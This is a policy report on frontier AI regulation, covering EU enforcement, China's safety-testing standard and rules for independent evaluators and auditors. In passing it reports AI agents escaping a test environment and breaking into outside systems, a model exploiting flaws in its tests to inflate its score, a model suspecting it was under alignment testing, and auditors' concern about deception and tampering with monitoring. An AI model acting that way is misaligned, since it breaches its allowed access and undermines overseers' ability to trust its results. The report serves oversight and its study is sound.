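The signatories may now be doing more than their published frameworks describe. A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework, but has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company with a weak public framework has given the AI Office a stronger one.

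A month after the Code's publication, METR (2025) also turned it back into a company document by releasing a template framework that anyone can copy for free. In the November edition, METR marked which parts of the Code or the Act each clause came from. The template makes it easy for a latecomer to write a policy, but the staff and computing power for the tests cost as much as before, so some adopters may write a policy without running the tests.

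*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), an independent study, used several language models to sort questions from public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. It found no questions about self-replication, evading human oversight or automating AI development. Companies have private tests for some of these, so the result mainly shows how little outsiders can check with public tests.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades 18 models under the Code's four risks. It uses 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, presented in their original form, reworded, and as longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Users can grade a model by its average or its worst result, and this choice can change the grade. The Code also leaves the choice to each developer, so two companies with identical results could reach different conclusions about risk.

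### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code. Six of them have frontier safety frameworks: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. The other fifteen are IBM, Mistral AI, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Domyn, Almawave, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI, which also has a framework, signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the smaller companies took on few obligations by signing, because that chapter applies to them only if they build a model with systemic risk.

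Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected to the copyright rules, which it called an overreach. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed either. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign if they sell in Europe. Meta has to show compliance by other means, as does xAI for transparency and copyright.

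The other five companies with frontier safety frameworks, Meta, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and G42, have not signed the Code. Mistral has, although it had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 without publishing a framework. If Mistral releases a model with systemic risk, it will have to write a framework and give it to the AI Office. The law can therefore require a framework from a company that ignored a voluntary promise to produce one, though the public may never see it.

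### Late standards and the Omnibus

The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards. The Commission then proposed postponing the duties that depended on them, as part of the Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have applied. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

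Postponement gives the committee more time but leaves companies without a standard to follow. Just Security describes a government agency that wants to use an AI system to screen benefit claims for fraud. No standard specifies how many innocent people the system may flag, so the agency or its supplier decides and records its reasons. If the system later causes harm, courts will look at that record because they have little else to judge by. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud after using a risk-scoring algorithm, and it had no outside benchmark that would have forced an earlier correction.

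Some questions are also hard to settle in a technical committee. The Act requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and open to human oversight, but people may not be able to oversee the most accurate design effectively. Choosing between accuracy and oversight is a political decision, and if a standard leaves it open, companies will make it themselves.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, although SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that older models have until 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

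Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test models and how they monitor models after release (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She described outside testing as a duty under the Act. The Act requires evaluations, including adversarial tests, but the detailed rule on independent evaluators comes from the Code. A company that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, could argue that good internal tests are enough.

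The office also looked into incidents from the summer. Hundreds of OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Virkkunen met the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October and soon afterwards confirmed that the office had asked both companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring. On 6 November it sent them further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

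The Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore fail to detect an incident without violating the deadline.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code, which covers risks during development, so they promised more than the Act would require if it excludes testing. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act.

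The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, but some outlets already call this an investigation. In early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales.

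### The Brussels Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe through the market. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules in other countries even though no law there requires it. In its de jure form, other governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for them. According to Network Law Review, her conditions for the effect include that regulation does not change demand for the product much and that companies cannot easily split the product into European and non-European versions.

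Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They expected parts of the Act to have both de facto and de jure effects. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large American companies with high-risk systems, and the de jure effect for countries that trade heavily with the EU. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy European rules.

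Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts only a limited Brussels Effect, and Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the Act could even reduce the global reach of EU policy. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* observes that EU policymakers have adopted the idea of a Brussels Effect when presenting their laws, so their claims about those laws' reach deserve some caution.

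Nobody can yet test the prediction about high-risk systems, because the Omnibus postponed those duties. For general-purpose models, the early evidence is weak. Anthropic published its safety policy almost two years before the Code, and much of the resemblance between European rules and American practice therefore comes from Brussels copying companies. xAI published its final framework in the month the EU duties began, but it had already promised one at Seoul. Seven months after the Code appeared, Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause. The Code did not prevent this because it lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

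### One version or two

A company that sells in Europe must comply with EU rules there, but it can choose whether to do the same elsewhere. It will use one version everywhere if the extra cost of complying in the rest of the world, including lost sales, is less than the cost of keeping a separate version for those markets.

The size of the European market affects whether the company sells in Europe at all, but it isn't part of this comparison. If E is the company's European profit before compliance costs and F is the cost of complying there, the company will stay if E is greater than F plus the smaller of C and D.

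The numbers in this example are all invented, and costs are in millions of euros per model. A developer faces two European rules. One requires outside tests of a model's hacking ability, and the other requires a filter that checks every request for help with weapons.

| Rule | Complying in Europe (F) | Complying elsewhere too (C) | Keeping a separate version (D) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
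| Outside tests | 5 | 1 | 30 | One version |
| Filter | 10 | 40 | 3 | Two versions |

Extending the tests outside Europe costs little because the developer sells the same model everywhere, so the results already apply. To sell an untested model there, it would have to build a different one. The filter costs money on every request and drives away some customers, while software that switches it off outside Europe is cheap. The developer would pay 15 million euros to comply in Europe, plus 1 million for the tests and 3 million for the version without the filter, so it will stay in Europe if it earns more than 19 million there.

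Small changes can reverse the result. If a better filter cost only 2 million to run in the rest of the world, the developer would leave it on everywhere. Public opinion can have the same effect, because a company that protects Europeans but not Americans from the same danger may lose customers, which raises D.

### Why tests may travel further than safeguards

A test result describes a model, so it holds wherever that model is sold, and the developer pays for the test only once. Many safeguards instead run outside the model on each request, and the developer can switch them on or off by country.

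This difference does not hold for every safeguard. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, making a second version without that training takes work, so the model will probably refuse them wherever it is released. Protecting the weights from theft also benefits everyone, since a copy stolen from a server in Texas could do harm in Europe.

The Code's requirement to test before release may not apply outside Europe. It requires evaluations before a model goes on the European market, but a developer can release the model elsewhere first. Suppose the tests take 20 business days, sales outside Europe bring in 2 million euros per business day, and a separate launch costs 3 million euros. Waiting for the results would cost the developer 40 million euros in sales, so it would launch elsewhere first. The results would still apply to the model used in other countries, but they would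 come too late to stop its release there.

People elsewhere also need to see the results to benefit from them. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce risk. The experts who drafted the safety chapter urged the office to work much more closely with other jurisdictions, using what it learns from these reports while respecting trade secrets. Until it does, a government outside Europe may know that a company tested a model for the AI Office but not what the tests found.

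## Testing standards in China

China's government sets the criteria that public AI services must meet, whereas developers that sign Europe's Code of Practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public has had to test it against the government's criteria and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this process. The compulsory test mostly covers the content of a model's answers. Testing whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, or lead to a loss of control, is still voluntary.

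### Who has to file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services requires providers to pass a security assessment and file before release if their service could sway public opinion or mobilise people (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The duty therefore depends on a service's influence, whereas the European Union looks at the computing power used in training. A modest chatbot with a large audience has to file, but a laboratory's most capable model probably doesn't if only its own staff use it.

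A provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing nationally. A company that builds an application on a model someone else has already filed only has to register the application locally. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing new filings, the CAC also tells companies with live applications to display the underlying model's name and its filing or registration number.

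| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two rows come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), with the 2024 figures calculated by subtraction. The August figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), which cautions that the totals do not equal the number of models or companies. Filings have become more frequent during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 new filings for January and February, compared with 133 for September and October.

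### What the safety test measures

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets the details of the test. The current version is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the Standardization Administration of China published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 types of risk in five groups and suggests a minimum number of test questions for each type.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Questions per type |
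|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, region, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
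| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 20 |

An assessor first builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and medium the service supports, and updates it monthly. People then judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. Software checks another sample of at least 1,000, using keywords and models trained to classify text. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines these answers as the model's raw output, so a company cannot reach 90 percent by filtering out bad answers before users see them.

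A second test covers refusals. The assessor prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then samples at least 300 of each. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive subject.

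Only the 90 percent pass rate is in the standard's main requirements. The question banks, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", although the main text points to that appendix for the method. The standard also covers training data. For example, a company may not use a source if more than 5 percent of its material is "illegal and unhealthy".

A score based on a random sample of 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A model that would pass on 88 percent of all the questions in the bank has about a 3 percent chance of reaching 90 percent in the sample. The choice of questions matters more than sampling error, because the standard does not supply them and two companies could report the same score on banks of very different difficulty. The pass rate is also an average across all risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained 50 on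 discrimination by health, a model that failed every one would lose only about 2.5 points and could still pass.

### From guidance to national standard

TC260 released a preliminary draft of its requirements in October 2023, two months after the Interim Measures took effect. It published the finished guidance, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. A draft national standard appeared that May, and the government issued the final text in April 2025, to take effect on 1 November. The national standard was issued 14 months after the guidance, while ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from project approval to publication. Chinese companies had already filed 302 services by the end of 2024, before the final text was issued.

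GB/T 45654 is formally a recommended standard, but companies care about it because they need to file. According to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing. European harmonised standards work similarly.

Forty-one organisations drafted the standard, including universities, government institutes (one of them under the Ministry of Public Security) and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Developers therefore helped write a test that they have to pass. Two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, had promised governments at Seoul in 2024 that they would publish a frontier safety framework, and neither did. That they broke this promise but helped draft a standard that affects their access to the Chinese market is better evidence of coercion than the filing totals, which would also have grown if companies had just launched more products.

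Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Still, the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is about six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October. Many of the 14,000 may have broken rules other than those on filing and registration, but the figure suggests that the official list may not cover the whole market.

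### Promises through an industry alliance

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the voluntary Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to manage security vulnerabilities and fix them promptly.

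An updated version came out at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and five more companies signed. The new version added a promise to strengthen assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but the phrase is vague enough that a signatory could satisfy it with almost any test.

Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, signed the Chinese ones. Companies may find it easier to make commitments to a domestic alliance than to foreign governments. The Chinese commitments were also less demanding. At Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Zhang and colleagues report nothing in the Chinese text that goes as far.

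### Yellow lines and red lines

The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western company framework came from outside the large developers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers to adopt. It has two kinds of threshold, yellow lines and red lines. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. A model that crosses a red line can face restrictions on further development or release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

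| Element | Western company frameworks | GB/T 45654 | Industry commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Yes, at the leading developers | Yes | Promised | Recommended |
| Thresholds | Dangerous capabilities, in nine of twelve | 90 percent of answers free of listed risks | None reported | Yellow and red lines |
| Severe risks | Usually weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Not among the 31 types | Abuse "in frontier fields" | Biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control |
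| Stopping development | Conditions in eight of twelve | No | None reported | Possible after a red line |
| Who has to follow it | The company that wrote it, by its own choice | In practice, providers that need to file | Signatories, by their own choice | Nobody |

The Shanghai framework uses the same sequence of test, threshold and safeguard that Anthropic introduced in 2023. Zhang and colleagues do not mention whether the framework acknowledges Western precedents. Its tests are some evidence of borrowing, since for biology it prescribes WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks from American research groups. Shared benchmarks are weaker evidence than Naver's copied numbers, because researchers everywhere use the same public tests.

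Another Chinese document is more explicit about its sources. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute with government ties, reported on the security of AI models that write code. Its report referred to risk frameworks from the European Union, the United Kingdom and major developers.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The same institute, an outside body, tested 15 models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often a person without professional skills could obtain complete attack code, which is close to the question that Western cyber thresholds address.

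The developers disclose much less. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published any results from risk evaluations. Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 policy documents from the United States and China and found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice of defining and testing for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted it systematically.

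China's filing rules do not require companies to report the results of tests for severe risks, so a company can keep a bad result to itself. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that has disclosed no such risks has tested for them. Unpublished tests may still influence a company's decisions, and several Western developers also publish little.

### Two readings of the record

Read favourably, China's record suggests that compulsory testing spreads faster and more evenly than voluntary testing. The number of filed services rose fourfold in 22 months. Every public service covered by the rules must meet the same pass rate, whether it comes from Baidu or a start-up, and the rules also apply to small firms that build on other companies' models. By contrast, eight of the twenty companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments had published no frontier safety framework a year and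 a half later, and the published frameworks, though similar in outline, often differ in how specific they are.

The tests are not entirely even across companies, since their question banks can differ in difficulty. The CAC's notices also leave out scores, so a customer can learn that a service has filed but not whether it scored 90 percent or 99. On the four-step scale, filing adds a written rule and a form of outside check, though outsiders can see little of the practice or the check.

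Critics say this system mainly spreads content control. The standard calls for 50 questions on each political risk and 20 on each risk to privacy or health. For software that screens text, it suggests at least 200 keywords per political risk and 100 per type of discrimination. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, argues that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of AI systems. Zhang and colleagues, who generally write favourably about Chinese regulation, agree that it mainly targets content and security harms rather than catastrophes.

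The standard covers more than content control. Of its 31 risk types, 23 concern matters other than socialist core values, including discrimination, privacy and copyright, which regulators in other countries also worry about. The more serious objection is that the list omits weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A few broad entries, such as endangering national security, might cover a request for a bomb recipe, but they would not lead a tester to measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

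Zhang and colleagues want regulators to fill this gap by requiring tests for catastrophic risks and making frontier safety policies compulsory. Their co-author Geng Hong of Fudan University, which helped draft GB/T 45654, is almost certainly the Hong Geng listed among the standard's drafters, so at least one expert who worked on the existing test supports the proposal.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks. The framework is not binding, but it could become a standard, as the nonbinding guidance of February 2024 did when it became GB/T 45654. Regulators could not simply add these risks to the existing test, however. A failure rate of one answer in ten may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too high for instructions on growing a pathogen. A bank of questions also cannot show what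 an agent would do during several hours of unsupervised work.

### Testing across borders

China's Standardization Administration issued GB/T 45654 and also represents the country in ISO. China hosted the first meeting of ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, and the committee's chair worked for Huawei at the time, but neither fact shows how much China influenced the committee's standards.

China has had less contact with the group of government institutes that wrote the common testing guide. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, reports in an article on the British institute that China was not a founding member of the institutes' network but has since set up its own institute. China signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian call nor the Paris Call. It is also building an alternative forum. The Merits & Tree digest records a July 2026 ceremony in Shanghai to sign an agreement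 creating a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Testing is also on the agenda between Beijing and Washington. At a summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would let each side learn from the other without obliging either to adopt the other's practices.

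The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Following this rule would not require either country to test a model.

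Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs among the strains on US-China relations. Governments trying to slow each other's AI industries have a reason to keep their best tests private, because a test for a dangerous capability reveals what the tester knows about it.

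The incident channel may be easier to agree on, since neither side would have to explain its methods. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. China already has a definition for domestic use. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. The United States would have to accept or renegotiate this classification before the two sides could use the same terms.

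## Rules for independent evaluators and auditors

Whether a government sets the criteria for a safety test, as China's does, or a developer writes its own, outsiders have to trust the result unless someone independent checks it. Between August 2025 and May 2026, developers, evaluators and researchers published four sets of rules for such checks. The developers' texts give much useful guidance on running a sound test, but on what the checker may see, who pays and who can stop publication, they either leave control with the developer or leave the question open.

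### Who wrote the four texts

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes what member companies do or are considering. The Forum does not present it as a standard.

A network of independent evaluation organisations wrote AEF-1, whose full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The invitation to the network's public launch in San Diego, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a version dated 4 December 2025. Most of AEF-1's lead authors work for Transluce, METR or the biosecurity group SecureBio, which all test models.

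*Frontier AI Auditing* followed in January 2026. Its corresponding author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, a non-profit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief (Fortune, 2026). The other 47 authors come from universities, think tanks, an insurer and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and none lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. Not every author necessarily endorses every claim. Several would gain if auditing became routine, because their employers could do the work.

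Four of the first seven people named on AEF-1 also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two texts are not independent. The AI institutes' shared guide had the same weakness.

The last text, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), comes from a single developer, which hopes its advice will inform national and international standards.

### What outsiders check

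The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs for outsiders:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from the results to the release decision.
- Robustness assessments use the outsiders' own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise, for example when a biologist designs a test for the company's internal team.

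A company can truthfully report outside involvement in all three cases, but a biologist who helps design an internal test has not checked the company's conclusions.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described the company's practice in almost the same way, as independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject experts. OpenAI could have taken these categories from the Forum, or the Forum from OpenAI, because OpenAI is a member and the Forum was describing what its members did.

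OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI used a methodology review, sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This showed readers where the reviewers and the company had disagreed, which a statement that experts had reviewed the work would not have done.

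*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one part of a developer and wrong about the danger the developer poses. The paper calls this an abstraction error. For example, the public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a riskier model internally. A model that passed its checks may behave differently after the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination, and a company may secure its public service but leave the servers that hold its model weights exposed. The Forum explicitly left broader auditing out of its report, so a developer could follow all of the Forum's advice without letting anyone look for such problems.

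### Making a result believable

OpenAI advises evaluators to first state which claim they are testing. The claim may be about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. Each claim needs a different "harness", OpenAI's term for the prompts, tools and control software around the model. To find the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest setup a capable user might build. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget in advance.

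The number of tokens (small pieces of text) a model is allowed to process can greatly affect its test results. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest limit.

Two other examples show why evaluators need to examine a model's behavior and reasoning as well as its score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about six hours. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that doing well might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those trials its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared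 with none of the control trials.

OpenAI deserves credit for publicising both examples, which concern its own models. It asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its coding agent, which makes sense because customers use it. Its suggestion to use the open-source version of Codex as a common setup for comparing different developers' systems calls for more caution, because a rival's model may do worse in software that OpenAI built. OpenAI concedes that tailoring the setup to every system would be better, but considers it impractical.

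### Scope, access, payment and publication

OpenAI's playbook does not cover payment or the right to publish, so the middle column below draws on an earlier post, from November 2025, in which the company described its terms on both.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scope? | The developer chooses when and how deeply outsiders test | OpenAI chooses the kind of assessment; in open-ended tests, evaluators use their own methods | Auditors choose their methods and can change the scope as problems emerge |
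| What can outsiders see? | "Only the minimum information necessary" | By default, versions that are public or ready for release; more when the evaluation requires it | More at each level of assurance, up to the whole company |
| Who pays? | Left open, with a call for sustainable funding | OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, whatever the result; some decline | Auditors disclose financial ties; at high assurance, someone other than the company pays |
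| Who controls publication? | Left open | OpenAI must approve publications in writing | The company can correct facts; the public gets at least a summary, and the board gets the full report |

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it published go further than those two aims require. Under them, confidential information includes the evaluator's own work, the terms of the contract, and anything the evaluator learns from a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If OpenAI shelved a model because outside tests went badly, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to publish the findings. The same would apply to tests of a version without safeguards, since the public never gets that version. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

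These are sample clauses, and individual agreements may differ. OpenAI has also accepted the EU Code of Practice's limit on publication delays, but that limit covers only tests of released models.

Secret contracts also make it hard to tell who meets AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects, but had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were undisclosed. Under the sample clauses, an evaluator would need OpenAI's consent to publish their contract as proof of its independence.

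### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, because an auditor who spent three weeks with one model should not claim as much certainty as one who spent three years inside the company.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | Conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
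|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Testing found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Well-hidden abilities, other systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the models' inner workings, samples of training and test logs, release decisions, past incidents, staff from several departments | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rule this time | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
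| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, training data, computing records, internal messages about safety | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on the hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by separate teams | The company kept to an agreed limit even if it tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

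The level measures certainty, not safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and some professions would not call the work an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but assumes that the company isn't lying. At AAL-3 the auditor mostly drops that assumption. AAL-4 is for parties with strong reasons to distrust each other. The paper's example is the United States and China verifying each other's compliance with basic safety standards.

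Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, although some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets, and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

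### One claim at AAL-1 and AAL-3

If a developer claims that its new model gives no serious help with a biological weapon, an auditor cannot check the claim in that form, because it doesn't specify who is getting help, compared with what, or how much help is serious. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, makes the same point about the claim that a system is "fair", and writes that auditors need criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A better version of the developer's claim would be that people with introductory biology who use the model succeed at key laboratory steps at most five percentage points more often than people with only a web search.

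At AAL-1, the auditor has perhaps three weeks, which is too short for a laboratory study. Instead, the auditor asks the model private test questions with the safety filters off, has a few biologists try to get dangerous help from it, and reads the developer's account of its own study. The Frontier Model Forum suggests checking whether the questions cover the steps that would hold back a weapon-maker or only general microbiology.

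Now suppose the model fails all 60 attempts at a difficult planning task. That result is statistically consistent with a true success rate of almost 5 percent. At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one success, though they would also have to recognise the good plan among the bad ones. The auditor can report finding no evidence of serious help on these tasks in three weeks, but not that the model is unable to help or that the company has no more dangerous model in its laboratory.

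Readers also need enough detail to judge a test for themselves. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers describe chemical and biological tests in their model reports, including what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions.

Nobody has yet done an AAL-3 audit, so the rest of the example is a guess. By the second year, the auditor has examined every model the company has, including those that only staff use. The auditor searches the training data for the virology papers that the company says it removed, and retrains a copy of the model to see whether the dangerous knowledge comes back. The auditor checks computing records for any model the company trained but did not mention. Automatic monitoring raises an alert when engineers change a safety filter. The auditor also reads the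 raw records of the laboratory study, including those of participants who dropped out.

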